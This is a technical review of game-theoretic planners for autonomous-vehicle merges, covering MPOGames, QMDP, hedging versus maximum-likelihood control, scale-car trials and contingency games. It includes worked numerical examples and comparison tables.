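Solving for an equilibrium means optimising two cars' motion over 60 time steps, or three seconds. Updating a belief over two modes takes only two evaluations of a bell curve and a rescaling, and the hedged control is little more than a weighted average. If these steps ran in sequence, each belief update would have to wait for the equilibrium solver. MPOGames therefore splits the loop into three processes, one for the equilibrium solver, one for the belief update and hedged control, and one for the tracker. The belief and the control refresh much more often than the equilibria.

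This is reasonable because an equilibrium goes out of date slowly. Suppose a solution takes a tenth of a second to compute, and in that time the other driver unexpectedly brakes at 4 metres per second squared. When the solution arrives, the other car is only 2 centimetres behind its predicted position and 0.4 metres per second slower. Until then, the planner can evaluate the stored policies and value functions at the cars' actual positions, because they apply to any nearby state.

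The belief can change much faster. Suppose the other driver is expected to accelerate at 1 metre per second squared in one mode and to brake at the same rate in the yielding mode, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A single observation of the driver braking at 4 metres per second squared shifts the odds towards yielding by a factor of about 3,000. A planner that waited for new equilibria before using this observation would act on an outdated belief in the meantime.

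### A one-step game with an exact answer

Two agents start at 0 on a line, and each moves once without seeing the other's move. Agent 2 wants to end near $+1$ or near $-1$ and slightly prefers $+1$. Agent 1, the ego agent, wants to end up wherever agent 2 does. Both also pay for effort:

$$J^1 = \tfrac12(u^1)^2 + \tfrac32(u^1-u^2)^2,$$

$$J^2 = \tfrac12(u^2)^2 - \ln\left(e^{-\frac32(u^2-1)^2} + e^{-\frac32(u^2+1)^2-\varepsilon}\right).$$

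The logarithm acts as a smooth minimum, so agent 2's objective is roughly the distance penalty for the nearer target, plus $\varepsilon$ if that target is $-1$.

At a temperature of 1, agent 2's maximum-entropy policy is proportional to $e^{-J^2}$. The exponential undoes the logarithm and leaves a sum of two terms. Writing $u$ for agent 2's move and completing the square in each term gives

$$\tfrac12u^2 + \tfrac32(u\mp1)^2 = 2\left(u\mp\tfrac34\right)^2 + \tfrac38.$$

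The policy is therefore a mixture of two bell curves with means of $+0.75$ and $-0.75$, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their weights are $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$ and $e^{-\varepsilon}/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$, so agent 2's average move is $\tfrac34\tanh(\varepsilon/2)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, agent 2 goes right with probability 0.525 and left with probability 0.475.

Agent 1's expected cost is quadratic in its own move. Setting the derivative to zero gives

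$$u^1 + 3\left(u^1 - \mathbb{E}[u^2]\right) = 0, \qquad u^1 = \tfrac34\,\mathbb{E}[u^2] = \tfrac{9}{16}\tanh(\varepsilon/2).$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 0.03, so agent 1 hardly moves. The paper by So and colleagues gives a factor of 0.25, but the algebra gives 9/16. The case of large $\varepsilon$ confirms 9/16, because agent 2 then almost always goes right, by 0.75 on average, and agent 1's best response is three quarters of that. The error hardly matters when $\varepsilon$ is small, because both expressions go to zero as agent 2's preference disappears.

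The linear-quadratic solver gives quite different answers. Depending on its starting guess, it finds agent 2 at about $+0.73$ and agent 1 at $+0.55$, or agent 2 at $-0.73$ and agent 1 at $-0.55$. These positions barely change as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, even though agent 2 is then almost equally likely to choose either target. A perfectly rational agent's value at an equilibrium does not depend on costs far from it, so a local approximation loses little. But a noisy agent might end up at the other target, so its exact policy has to take that target into account.

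Average cost to agent 1 in the one-step game, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$

| Agent 1's move | Agent 2 goes right | Agent 2 goes left | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+0.55$ (commits to one equilibrium) | 0.59 | 3.06 | 1.76 |
| $+0.03$ (exact solution) | 1.16 | 1.28 | 1.22 |

Committing to the right costs agent 1 about 0.54 more on average. When agent 2 does go right, though, it costs 0.57 less.

MPOGames combines the two approximate equilibria. Agent 2's value is 0.09 in the right equilibrium and 0.17 in the left, so the maximum-entropy prior gives a belief of 0.52 in the right and 0.48 in the left. The paper labels these values as agent 1's and prints them in the opposite order, which would favour the left. Read as agent 2's, they give the published belief, and adding agent 1's nearly equal values does not change it after rounding. Agent 1's cost has the same curvature in both modes, so the hedged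 move is the belief-weighted average, $0.52\times0.55 - 0.48\times0.55$, or about 0.02. The difference in cost from the exact answer is negligible.

However, this test favours the method. Agent 2's objective does not depend on where agent 1 goes, so the agents have nothing to negotiate. The game also ends after one move, which leaves no time to learn, whereas agents in a real merge can learn as they go. A position halfway between the targets is safe here but may be dangerous in a merge.

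### What QMDP leaves out

MPOGames leaves open how to solve the decision problem that the belief creates. To limit computation, So and colleagues chose QMDP, which Michael Littman, Anthony Cassandra and Leslie Kaelbling introduced in 1995. If a fuller solution uses a tree of possible observations, its computation grows exponentially with the length of the plan. QMDP reuses the value functions from the equilibrium solver, so choosing a control takes the same time whether the game covers one second or ten. The longer game still takes longer to solve, but the slower process handles that computation.

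The price is optimism. A driver who is sure to know the mode after the next step, as QMDP assumes, can always do at least as well as one who is not. Ignoring the entropy terms, the future cost that QMDP uses is therefore never higher than the true one:

$$\sum_z b(z)\,V^{1,z}(x) \;\le\; V^1(x,b).$$

QMDP assumes that the other driver's intention will become known whatever the ego vehicle does, so it places no value on the information an action reveals. In the merge from the worked example, the other driver will yield with probability 0.6. Suppose the ego vehicle has one more moment before it must either go or yield. It can hold its speed at a cost of 0.3 and learn nothing, or edge towards the lane at a cost of 0.5, which makes the other driver reveal their intention.

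Once the ego vehicle knows the mode, its average cost is $0.6\times0 + 0.4\times1 = 0.4$. QMDP adds this to both options, gets 0.7 for holding speed and 0.9 for edging over, and holds speed. But holding speed reveals nothing about the mode, so the ego vehicle's best next choice is to yield at an average cost of 2.2, for a total of 2.5. Edging over would have cost 0.9 in total. For the same reason, QMDP assigns no value to slowing down to watch the other driver longer.

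So and colleagues justify using QMDP by noting that it performs well when an action does little to reduce uncertainty. This condition fits a driver whose own approach speed reveals their intention, but it fits less well when the other driver is waiting for the ego vehicle to move. Other planners, including the online planner in *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025), choose actions partly for the information they reveal.

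Replacing QMDP with the *fast informed bound*, another standard approximation that is generally less optimistic, would not help. The two coincide, as So and colleagues point out, when the ego vehicle can observe the physical state of every car. The fast informed bound corrects for uncertainty that arises during the next step, but here the mode is fixed from the start and everything else is visible. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025) have since proved tighter bounds in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*. These bounds take longer to compute but made existing solvers faster on a wide range of benchmarks. Such solvers use the bounds to guide a fuller search, which takes more computation than MPOGames does at each step.

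How much the optimism matters also depends on the length of the step. In MPOGames a step lasts 0.05 seconds, and few drivers make their intentions clear in that time. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approximation for city driving, but its ego vehicle chooses among manoeuvres that last two seconds each. A driver may well have shown an intention by then, so the assumption is easier to accept. The ego vehicle is also committed to its first choice for longer in every possible future, which makes the planner account more fully for the uncertainty.

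QMDP also speeds up Jin and colleagues' planner by allowing parallel computation. The planner draws possible futures for all the surrounding traffic from a learned predictor. Once it has fixed the first manoeuvre, QMDP lets it treat each future as a separate problem with no uncertainty, and a processor can work on many of them in parallel. They report that this builds search trees 227 to 1,073 times as fast as an earlier single-threaded planner, and that driving scores level off at about 14 milliseconds of planning. The drawback is that the other road users follow their sampled trajectories whatever the ego vehicle does, whereas in MPOGames the other driver responds to the ego vehicle's position within each mode.

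### When the average of two good plans is a bad one

A few numbers make clear how badly averaging controls can go wrong when the ego vehicle could pass a pedestrian on either side. Suppose it passes 1.5 metres to the left in one mode and 1.5 metres to the right in the other. Let $y$ be the sideways position at which it passes, with the pedestrian at 0 and left counted as positive. The cost is the squared distance from the path for the true mode, plus a penalty of 20 for passing within 1 metre of the pedestrian. The quadratic approximations leave out the penalty, which is zero near both paths. With a belief $b$ in the left-hand mode, the planner minimises

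$$b\,(y-1.5)^2 + (1-b)\,(y+1.5)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad y = 1.5\,(2b-1).$$

At $b = 0.5$ the planner's solution is $y = 0$, which goes straight at the pedestrian. The planner estimates its cost at 2.25, but the true cost is 22.25. Committing to either side would have an average cost of 4.5. In this example, the averaged path clears the pedestrian only if the belief in one side is above 5/6.

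Replanning can correct this only while there is still room to swerve. At a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, moving over by 1 metre takes a second, or 10 metres of road at 10 metres per second. If the belief does not favour one equilibrium by that point, the vehicle has to brake. The expected costs don't account for this, because QMDP assumes at every step that the uncertainty will be resolved by the next one.

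A merge has the same structure, but along the road instead of across it. Averaging a plan that puts the ego vehicle ahead of the other car with one that puts it behind can keep the two side by side, which is safe as long as they are in separate lanes. Suppose the cars need to be 8 metres apart at the merge point, and the ego vehicle can speed up or brake at 3 metres per second squared. From level positions and equal speeds, it needs 2.3 seconds to open that gap by itself. If the planner is still averaging with less than 2.3 seconds left before the merge point, it relies on the other driver to open the rest of the gap.

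Jin and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging scores instead of controls. Their ego vehicle has nine manoeuvres to choose from: three paths, such as staying in lane or moving to the next one, each with a sideways offset of $-1$, 0 or $+1$ metre. The planner simulates each manoeuvre $a$ from the present state $s$ in $K$ sampled futures and picks the one with the highest average reward,

$$Q(b,a) \approx \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma V_k(s_k')\right],$$

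where $R$ is the immediate reward, $V_k$ the value of continuing from the resulting state $s_k'$ in future $k$, and $\gamma$ a discount factor. A path through the pedestrian can be on the menu. It scores badly because the simulation checks for collisions along the path itself, not only near the two good ones. The stage that smooths the chosen manoeuvre into a trajectory works in the same way, testing complete candidates against several futures and keeping the best.

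When a planner chooses from a menu of manoeuvres instead of averaging them, a small change in the belief can flip its choice between two that score almost equally. The maximum-likelihood planner is the clearest example of this. In the one-step game, its move jumps from $-0.55$ to $+0.55$ as the belief in agent 2 going right passes one half, whereas the MPOGames move shifts by about 0.01 for each percentage point. So and colleagues regard this smoothness as one of the method's main advantages, and their merge trials support this view. Near an obstacle, though, a planner cannot move smoothly from passing on the left to passing on the right as the belief changes, because some belief in between would send the vehicle into the obstacle.

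Near the merge point, the ego vehicle therefore needs a rule for committing to one equilibrium, or at least needs to check the averaged control against the real collision cost. MPOGames has no separate step for either.

### Costs and modes the planner takes as given

So and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle knows every driver's cost function and dynamics. They acknowledge that this is rarely true and suggest estimating the costs with inverse reinforcement learning. Hedging still depends on accurate cost functions. Suppose that in the one-step game agent 2's preference for the right is $\varepsilon = 2$, so that it goes right 88 percent of the time, while agent 1 still plans with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Agent 1 moves 0.03 when it should move 0.43, which makes its cost 0.32 higher than necessary. If it had committed to $+0.55$ instead, its cost would be only 0.03 higher than necessary.

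In a longer game, observations would correct a mistaken prior over the modes, but they can't correct an error that all the modes share. If the other driver prefers to travel 2 metres per second slower than the model assumes, they will be slower than predicted in both modes. Yielding is the slower mode, so it will fit the observations better. The belief will then drift towards "ego goes first" even if the driver doesn't intend to yield, and the planner may pull out in front of them.

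The set of modes is another input. Two starting guesses are enough for two cars and one lane, but three cars converging on the same lane can enter it in up to six orders, each of which needs its own guess and solution. So and colleagues leave open how to determine the number of equilibria. They also note that some games have a continuum of equilibria, like the ones in ALGAMES that differ in how far each car moves aside. Two probabilities can represent a driver's choice between going and yielding, but not how much room the driver will leave.

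MPOGames keeps the assumption from MMELQGames that the other driver knows the mode and thinks the ego vehicle knows it too. Another car running MPOGames would violate this assumption because it would also be uncertain about the mode. Pairs of such cars still merged successfully in the scale-car trials.

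## Merge tests of MPOGames in simulation and on scale cars

So and colleagues tested MPOGames on a two-car merge, first in a simulator and then with two tenth-scale cars. In both settings they compared it with a planner that sticks to one equilibrium and with one that follows whichever equilibrium currently looks more likely. The simulated race did not include the second comparison, so it left open whether hedging between equilibria improves on following the more likely one.

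### The simulated merge

Two tracks merge into one lane. Each car follows a *kinematic bicycle model*, which treats the front wheels as one wheel and the rear wheels as another, and assumes that the tyres do not slip. A driver controls the car's acceleration and how fast its steering angle changes. The planner stores each car's position both as map coordinates, which make it easy to measure the distance between the cars, and as distances along and from the centreline, which make it easy to stay on the track.

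The penalty for closeness is a quadratic function that drops faster and faster as the cars separate. This shape creates the two equilibria. Suppose the cars are due to arrive level, and driver $i$ can gain $u^i$ metres by the merge point at a cost of $\tfrac12(u^i)^2$. Let the shared penalty for a lead of $d = u^1 - u^2$ metres be $64 - d^2$ up to 8 metres and zero beyond that. If the other driver does nothing, the ego vehicle's cost is

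$$\tfrac12(u^1)^2 + 64 - (u^1)^2 = 64 - \tfrac12(u^1)^2,$$

which falls whether the ego vehicle speeds up or slows down. Arriving level is therefore not an equilibrium, and the cars end up 8 metres apart with one or the other in front.

The potential function that the solver minimises here is $P = \tfrac12(u^1)^2 + \tfrac12(u^2)^2 + 64 - d^2$ for leads of up to 8 metres. $P$ is 64 when the cars are level and 16 at each of its two minima, where one car gains 4 metres and the other drops back 4. Kavuncu, Yaraneri and Mehr showed in *Potential iLQR* (2021) that the potential-game shortcut works for any number of agents if both agents in each pair penalise closeness to each other equally, even if the penalty differs between pairs.

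They also point out that minimising the potential may find only some of the equilibria. In the example, the ego vehicle gaining all 8 metres while the other driver holds speed is also an equilibrium, because neither driver would benefit from a small change. But $P$ is 32 there, so the solver moves on to the even split.

So and colleagues compared three planners. The no-inference planner, like iLQGames and ALGAMES, solves the game from one starting guess and assumes the other driver is following the same equilibrium. The other two, MPOGames and a maximum-likelihood planner like that of Peters and colleagues, keep a belief over the two possible orders of the cars.

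### Mismatched modes and unsteady drivers

The no-inference planner merged well when the other car followed the same mode. When the modes differed, the cars collided if both tried to go first and stopped if both yielded. The second failure is the freezing robot problem, which occurs here even though the planner models how other drivers respond. It models those responses within only one equilibrium, so the ego vehicle keeps waiting for the other car to go. The other two planners can correct a wrong guess about the other car's mode because they update their beliefs from its controls.

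Next, So and colleagues slightly disturbed the other car's controls, which made its intention hard to read. The belief moved back and forth across one half, which made the maximum-likelihood planner's acceleration jump, while MPOGames kept the acceleration smooth.

Suppose the ego vehicle should accelerate at $+1$ m/s² in the first mode and $-1$ m/s² in the second. If the belief $b$ in the first mode falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the maximum-likelihood command changes by 2 m/s². With equal curvatures, the hedged command is $b - (1-b) = 2b - 1$, so it changes by only 0.04 m/s², from $+0.02$ to $-0.02$. Over one 0.05-second step, these changes produce a jerk of 40 m/s³ for the maximum-likelihood planner and 0.8 m/s³ for the hedged planner.

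Other methods can also steady a planner. The racing planner in *Open-Loop and Feedback Nash Trajectories for Competitive Racing with iLQGames* (2024), like ALGAMES, can start each search from its previous plan. A maximum-likelihood planner could similarly keep its current mode until the alternative reached a probability of, say, 70 percent, which would have made it a tougher baseline than the one So and colleagues used.

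### Two ways to update the belief

So and colleagues also ran the simulated merge with a hand-set bell curve, like the one in Peters and colleagues' particle filter, instead of the one MPOGames derives from the game. Both curves identified the correct mode. But with the hand-set curve, the probability of that mode fell again near the merge point, until the two modes looked about equally likely. The predicted trajectories had become very similar there, even though the wrong mode would have had a much higher cost.

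The width matters because the modes' predictions can differ very little after one step. If the modes predict accelerations of $+1$ and $-1$ m/s², the predicted speeds differ by only 0.1 m/s and the positions by 2.5 millimetres. Peters and colleagues used a variance of 0.1 for every part of the state. By a rough calculation, a car that follows one mode exactly then raises the odds of that mode by about 5 percent per step.

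In the maximum-entropy model, if the standard deviation of the other driver's acceleration is 2 m/s², the same observation multiplies the odds by 1.6. If the standard deviation shrinks to 0.5 m/s² near the merge point, where mistakes have worse consequences, the factor is about 3,000. The belief then becomes more decisive where it matters most, but a faulty measurement also does more damage. The comparison covered a single scenario, and a designer could also narrow the hand-set curve.

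### Ten trials per pairing

For the hardware trials, So and colleagues used TRIKart, a modified version of the F1Tenth research car. An OptiTrack motion-capture system measured the cars' positions, so neither car had to detect the other with its own sensors. The researchers ran two versions of the no-inference planner. Its starting guesses were biased towards going second in "Yield" and towards going first in "NoYield". A trial counted as a success if both cars reached the centre lane without colliding or stopping.

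Successful merges out of ten trials (each pairing appears once)

| First car | Against Yield | Against NoYield | Against maximum likelihood | Against MPOGames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | | | |
| NoYield | 10 | 2 | | |
| Maximum likelihood | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| MPOGames | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In every Yield–Yield trial, both cars stopped before the merge point, and noise led one of them to go only after a long delay. NoYield–NoYield was the only pairing with collisions. Its two successes came when hardware differences put one car well ahead of the other, which settled the merge order without any inference.

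These results are strong evidence for inferring the other car's mode, since both planners that did so merged every time, even against a car that would not adapt. The results do not show that hedging completes more merges, because the maximum-likelihood planner also succeeded in every trial.

The sample is too small to rule out a difference. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69 percent, the lower end of a 95 percent confidence interval. Each of the two inferring planners succeeded in all 40 of its trials across four pairings, which raises the lower limit to 91 percent if all the pairings are treated alike. A planner that failed one merge in twenty would still have about a 13 percent chance of completing 40 in a row. All the trials also started from the same initial conditions, so they show more about variation in the hardware than about how the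 planners handle different merges.

### Delay and oscillation

The simulations assumed that a planner could act on an observation immediately. On the scale cars, processing caused a delay, and when both cars used the maximum-likelihood planner, their accelerations swung back and forth before they merged. Two cars using MPOGames with the same delay drove more smoothly.

A simplified model shows how delay can cause this. Each of two identical cars initially assigns a 60 percent probability to going first, and each reacts to the other's acceleration 0.2 seconds earlier. At every step, a car divides its estimated odds of going first by 1.22 if it detects the other accelerating at 1 m/s², and multiplies them by 1.22 if it detects the other braking at the same rate. Smaller accelerations change the logarithm of the odds proportionally less.

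With the maximum-likelihood planner, both cars accelerate, each infers that the other is going first, and both brake. Each detects the other's braking only 0.2 seconds later, by which time its estimate has shifted too far toward yielding. The commands then flip between $+1$ and $-1$ m/s² every 0.35 seconds. When both cars hedge, they start at $+0.2$ m/s², and their acceleration fades to about 0.04 m/s² within half a second.

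Any slight difference between the cars grows, because the car more inclined to go makes the other more inclined to yield, which in turn makes the first even more inclined to go. In the model, this happens with both planners, which may be why the maximum-likelihood cars oscillated but still merged every time. It may also explain how two MPOGames cars settled which went first although neither knew the mode, whereas the theory assumes that the other driver knows it.

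Hedging cars are still sensitive to delay. In this model, they also keep swinging if a single observation changes the odds by a factor of more than about 2.4. A planner that reacts slowly therefore needs a temperature high enough to keep each observation from changing the odds too much.

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* presents a planner designed to amplify small differences. The paper was prompted by real deadlocks between self-driving cars from the same company. Identical planners in a symmetric situation choose identical actions, as in the Yield–Yield trials. The paper's method lets such planners take different roles without communicating.

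In the last hardware test, So and colleagues added a sine wave to the other car's controls to make its intentions hard to infer. The maximum-likelihood planner oscillated, as it had in simulation, and MPOGames again stayed smooth. The uncertainty came from the other car's driving, whereas in the earlier trials it came from the two planners reacting to each other. The evidence for smoothness is acceleration traces from individual runs, with no averages for jerk, delay or closest approach, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

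### Later tests

So and colleagues presented their results at a robotics conference in 2023. No one appears to have repeated the trials since or run MPOGames on a full-size car.

Other work supports the finding about mismatched modes. Engle and colleagues saw frequent collisions when simulated cars chose different equilibria. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* describes a similar failure in a simulated chase, where the pursuer computed an equilibrium in which the evader turned right at a boundary, while the evader computed one in which it turned left. The paper distinguishes agents that share one "brain" from agents that plan separately, and only the second group can disagree in this way. In the four-car hardware race in *Inertia-Corrected Newton Method For Generalized Nash Equilibria in Dynamic Games*, the cars avoided one another at close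 quarters from various starting positions, but they could not disagree in this way because a high-level planner computed a joint equilibrium and passed the trajectories to the individual cars' controllers.

*Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest later comparison of hedging with maximum likelihood. The ego vehicle is unsure of the other drivers' preferred speeds, which affect who goes first, so it solves a Bayesian game for the trajectory with the lowest expected cost over all the possible speeds. The other drivers know everyone's intentions.

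In one simulated merge, the ego vehicle assigned a 51 percent probability to the other driver being slow, but that driver was fast. The maximum-likelihood planner sped up and then had to brake hard, while the hedging planner merged smoothly. At an intersection with two other cars, the maximum-likelihood planner collided under the same near-even beliefs. Huang and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate the problem, and also ran 500 simulations of each scenario with varied starting positions and intentions.

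Average acceleration of the ego vehicle and average closest distance to other cars

| Planner | Merge: acceleration (m/s²) | Merge: distance (m) | Intersection: acceleration (m/s²) | Intersection: distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, fixed belief | 0.34 | 2.12 | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| Hedging, fixed belief | 0.29 | 2.35 | 0.87 | 2.83 |
| Maximum likelihood, updated belief | 0.33 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 2.87 |
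| Hedging, updated belief | 0.28 | 2.32 | 0.82 | 2.95 |

Hedging reduced acceleration and increased the closest distance in every comparison. But once both planners updated their beliefs, hedging's distance advantage shrank from 44 centimetres to 8 at the intersection and from 23 centimetres to 12 in the merge. At the intersection, updating alone helped the maximum-likelihood planner slightly more than hedging alone would have. The planners replanned only every two seconds, which makes a wrong commitment far more harmful than it would be with the 0.05-second steps of MPOGames.

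Huang and colleagues also ran the hedging planner on small robots moving at about 15 centimetres per second. The planner let a fast robot merge in front and a slow one merge behind. It took about 0.05 seconds to compute each plan. They did not run the maximum-likelihood planner on the robots. As in the MPOGames trials, motion capture supplied the positions and no person drove.

In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), a scale car negotiated an intersection without motion capture, using its onboard sensors and computer. Its controller ran 100 times a second. The tests included another car that braked unexpectedly. However, the experimenters set the controller in advance to play a Nash, leader or follower strategy.

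The shuttle-bus test by Panahandeh and colleagues involved a full-size vehicle and a human driver. As the bus approached a stop on a rainy day, a parked vehicle unexpectedly began to pull out. The bus moved left to keep its distance, passed the vehicle and returned to its path. The test covered only this encounter, and the planner did not weigh several equilibria. Panahandeh and colleagues also caution that errors in locating the centre of the other vehicle can affect the planner's performance.

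## Contingency games: one plan that branches when intentions become clear

A planner that hedges must make an assumption about how long its uncertainty will last. MPOGames assumes that the other driver's intention becomes clear after one step. A planner can also assume that the intention stays hidden for the whole horizon, and look for a single path that is acceptable in every case. Human drivers usually expect something in between. When a car ahead drifts towards the lane marking, the driver behind may lift off the accelerator for a second or two, expecting to know by then whether the car is changing lanes.

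A *contingency game* builds this expectation into the plan. The plan has one opening, which the ego vehicle follows whatever the other driver intends, and then splits at the *branching time*, $t_b$, into a separate continuation for each intention. Planners without game theory also use tree-shaped plans like this. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), contrasts this approach with fail-safe systems, which switch to a fallback only after detecting a hazard.

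Most of the planners below maintain a belief over the other driver's intention $\theta$ rather than over modes. The intention, such as a target lane or a preferred speed, determines that driver's goal or cost function.

### A replica for every intention

In *Multi-Hypothesis Interactions in Game-Theoretic Motion Planning*, Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) hold the belief fixed over the whole horizon. For each possible intention of another driver, they add a separate copy of that driver, called a replica, to the game. A car that might change lanes becomes two cars, one that changes lanes and one that stays in its lane. The probability of each intention then determines the ego vehicle's share of the effort to avoid a collision.

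Each replica has a hard constraint to keep clear of the ego vehicle, but the ego vehicle has no such constraint. Its cost instead includes every replica's cost, weighted by the odds of that intention:

$$\bar J^1 = J^1 + \sum_\theta \frac{p_\theta}{1-p_\theta}\,J^{2,\theta}.$$

If an intention has a probability of 0.01, the weight is about 0.01, and the ego vehicle leaves almost all the collision avoidance to the replica. If the probability is 0.99, the weight is 99. The ego vehicle then incurs a large penalty for forcing the replica to brake or swerve, so it stays out of the way.

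A small example shows why odds are a sensible weight. Two cars are level and have to end up 8 metres apart. The ego vehicle contributes $a$ metres, the replica contributes the other $8-a$, and each pays half the square of its contribution. Minimising

$$\tfrac12a^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\tfrac12(8-a)^2$$

gives $a = 8p$, so the ego vehicle's share of the work equals the probability of the intention. If the weight were $p$ itself, the ego vehicle would do only half the work even when it was certain.

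The method requires a feedback equilibrium. A replica's cost depends only on the replica's own motion, so in an open-loop game the ego vehicle could not affect the extra term.

Laine and colleagues solved three traffic examples. In the first, the ego vehicle passed a line of slow cars and slowed down more when one of them was more likely to pull out. In the second, it changed lanes ahead of an approaching car of unknown speed. Its behaviour was halfway between the two extremes when the probability of the faster speed was 0.66, rather than 0.5. In the third, a fast car was approaching from behind while another car might enter the same lane. When both possibilities were nearly certain, the ego vehicle chose a moderate speed that suited neither. Laine and colleagues noted that avoiding the merging car should take precedence and suggested adjusting the two probabilities by hand, although the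 adjusted values would no longer be probabilities.

A more basic difficulty is that when the ego vehicle assigns a low probability to a lane change, its plan relies on the other driver to avoid a collision if the lane change happens. A driver who hasn't checked the mirror will not do that. A planner that minimises expected cost would also weigh the severity of the collision.

Computing one plan in MATLAB took between 1.9 and 30.8 seconds. The two slowest cases combined poor starting guesses with many active constraints. Laine and colleagues believed that an efficient implementation could compute a plan in half a second, but they did not test the planner with repeated replanning.

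### Solving larger games in parallel

Huang and colleagues, whose simulations compared hedging with maximum likelihood, made planning with a fixed belief much faster. They also turn every intention into a player, which they call a type-player. Let $c_s$ be the cost that depends only on type-player $s$'s own trajectory $X^s$, and let $c_{sr}$ be the penalty for closeness between type-players $s$ and $r$ of different vehicles. The expected cost for $s$ is

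$$C_s = c_s(X^s) + \sum_{r} p(r\mid s)\,c_{sr}(X^s,X^r).$$

Multiplying this by $p(s)$ does not change which trajectory is best for $s$, but it turns the conditional probability $p(r\mid s)$ into the joint probability $p(s,r)$, which is the same for both members of the pair. If both also dislike closeness equally, one function covers all their problems:

$$P = \sum_s p(s)\,c_s(X^s) + \sum_{\text{pairs}} p(s,r)\,c_{sr}(X^s,X^r).$$

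This extends the potential-game shortcut of MPOGames to uncertain intentions. A local minimum of $P$ is a local Bayesian equilibrium.

Huang and colleagues minimise $P$ quickly with the *alternating direction method of multipliers* (ADMM), which splits a large optimisation into small ones that run in parallel. Each type-player improves its own trajectory, exchanges information with the type-players it might collide with, and repeats. Type-players that represent different intentions of the same vehicle cannot collide, so they do not need to exchange information.

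The games are large because of the number of intentions they include, even though the merge has only two vehicles and the intersection three. In one merge test, ten samples around 2.5 and 3.5 metres per second represented the other driver's possible preferred speeds, and each sample became a type-player.

Time to solve one game with a fixed belief, in seconds

| Solver | Merge, 3 type-players | Merge, 13 type-players | Intersection, 5 type-players | Intersection, 25 type-players |
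|---|---|---|---|---|
| iLQGames | 137 | over 600 | 254 | over 600 |
| Potential iLQR | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Huang and colleagues, one process | 0.28 | 1.0 | 0.34 | 1.7 |
| Huang and colleagues, parallel | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

In the intersection scenario, increasing the number of type-players fivefold made the parallel solver take 3.3 times as long and potential iLQR 164 times as long. The parallel solver ran one process per type-player on a two-processor server, so the largest game used 25 processes. A car's computer may not have that much spare capacity.

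The ego vehicle updates its belief between plans, but within each plan it still expects to learn nothing.

### A shared opening and separate continuations

Suppose a pedestrian crossing the road ahead from left to right hesitates and may turn back. If the pedestrian continues, the car can pass on the left. If the pedestrian turns back, the car can pass on the right. A single path that is safe in both cases has to stop short of the pedestrian, because either side could be blocked. An experienced driver slows a little and waits to see which side clears.

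Peters, Bajcsy and colleagues (2023), in *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction*, turned this reasoning into a game. Lasse Peters had also led the work on the particle filter for equilibria three years earlier. The ego vehicle plans one sequence of controls $U^{1,\theta}$ for each intention and minimises the belief-weighted cost

$$\min\ \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,J^1\!\left(U^{1,\theta},U^{2,\theta}\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_t^{1,\theta} = u_t^{1,\theta'}\ \text{ for all } t < t_b \text{ and all } \theta,\theta'.$$

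The constraint makes the ego vehicle's controls identical in every branch until the branching time. Each branch must also avoid collisions with the other agent's trajectory under the intention assumed in that branch. The version of the other agent with intention $\theta$ minimises its own cost $J^{2,\theta}(U^{1,\theta},U^{2,\theta})$, and the solution is an equilibrium between the ego vehicle and all these versions. The ego vehicle updates its belief about the other agent's intention before each new plan.

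The contingency game is open-loop, like the one in ALGAMES, so the ego vehicle's plan does not exploit its influence on the other agent. The solver also finds only one local equilibrium for each intention. In the pedestrian example, Peters and colleagues fix the passing side by constraining the car to go behind the pedestrian. In a merge, either order can be an equilibrium under the same intention, so each order would need its own branch.

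To find the equilibrium, they collect the optimality conditions of all the agents into one system. Each constraint $h \ge 0$ has a price $\lambda$, and the two must satisfy

$$0 \le h \;\perp\; \lambda \ge 0,$$

which means that neither is negative and at least one is zero. A constraint therefore has a price only when it restricts the plan. Mathematicians call such a system a *mixed complementarity problem*, and a general solver for it, PATH, dates from 1995. Its answer is only a candidate equilibrium until it passes the curvature check that the MMELQGames search leaves out.

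### What the branching time changes

At $t_b = 1$ the branches share no controls. Each term in the sum then contains its own $U^{1,\theta}$, so the ego vehicle can minimise the terms separately and the belief has no effect. It solves an ordinary game for each intention, as if that intention were certain. The car can execute only one first control, so it has to pick a branch. If it picks the most likely one, it is a maximum-likelihood planner, which Peters and colleagues call *certainty-equivalent*.

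At $t_b = T$ the plan never branches. The ego vehicle looks for one sequence of controls $U^1$ that minimises

$$\sum_\theta b(\theta)\,J^1\!\left(U^1,U^{2,\theta}\right),$$

which is a planner with a fixed belief. At $t_b = 2$ only the first control is shared.

A merge example with invented numbers shows what happens in between. The ego vehicle must gain 4 metres by the merge point if the other driver yields, or lose 4 metres if the other driver goes. It has ten steps left and can gain or lose at most 1 metre in each. The penalty for each step is half the square of the distance gained or lost. The vehicle assigns probability 0.9 to the other driver yielding.

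Illustration: the best plan for each branching time

| Branching time | Shared steps | First move (metres) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.40 or −0.40, depending on the branch | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.32 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 5 | +0.20 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 8 or later | 7 or more | No plan can reach both targets | |

The later the intention becomes clear, the less the ego vehicle can act on its guess, because it has to keep both targets within reach. If it has to wait six steps for the intention to become clear, it has to hold its position even though it is 90 percent sure of its guess.

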